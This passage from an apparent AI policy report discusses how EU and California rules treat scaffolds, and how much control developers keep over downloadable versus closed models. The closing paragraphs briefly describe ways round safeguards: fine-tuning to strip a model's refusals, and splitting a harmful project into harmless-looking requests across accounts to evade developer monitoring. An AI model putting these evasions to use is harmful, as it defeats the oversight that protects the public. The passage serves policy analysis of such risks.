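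### Why scaffolds fall outside the rule

Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so the ratio is zero however much the scaffold improves the system. Searching for a better scaffold can take thousands of rollouts, but these run the model without training it. The broader test of "significant change" probably doesn't apply either, because it concerns changes to the model, which a scaffold doesn't make.

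The company that builds the scaffold may still have duties for the finished product. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says that the original provider remains responsible for the model, and the company that builds it into a system is responsible for the system. The Act's duties for systems depend mainly on their use. If the firm adapted its expense agent to screen job applicants, the system would fall into the Act's high-risk category, which requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A scaffold that made a model much better at a dangerous task would not necessarily fall into that category.

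European rules therefore deal with powerful scaffolds mainly through the original developer. Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to METR, the code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and its examples include scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. Providers must also update their risk assessment if they have reason to think it no longer holds. A much better scaffold from another company could be such a reason, if the provider knows about it.

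California's Senate Bill 53 also focuses on developers. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

### Downloadable models and models behind an interface

How much control a developer keeps depends on whether people can download the weights.

| | Downloadable weights | Access through an interface |
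|---|---|---|
| Who can fine-tune the model | Anyone with suitable hardware | Customers the developer allows |
| What the developer sees of the fine-tuning | Nothing | The training data and the tuned model |
| Who can build a scaffold | Anyone | Any customer |
| What the developer sees of the scaffold | Nothing | The prompts and the model's replies |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | No, people keep their copies | Yes |

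Testers of a downloadable model must therefore assume that someone will fine-tune it, perhaps to remove its refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data protects better than refusals do, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge to draw on. But in October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its blog that this protection, though effective in open protein models, would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The institute also found in 2026 that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing closed models can therefore give some warning of what open models, which anyone can fine-tune, will soon be able to do.

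A developer that keeps its weights private can inspect customers' training data, reject a job or stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing. It has this control only while the weights are secure, which is why Anthropic's policy also covers attackers who steal or modify them.

Developers have less control over scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what goes in and out of the interface, and restrict features or the number of requests when they see a risk. If the expense firm uses a closed model, the developer can see its instructions, its tool descriptions and each proposed claim, but not the hook that blocks a claim or what happens in the finance system afterwards. An attacker could also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, spread them over several accounts, and send the most suspicious ones to a downloadable model. The developer would then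 see only fragments, and might have no reason to block any of them.
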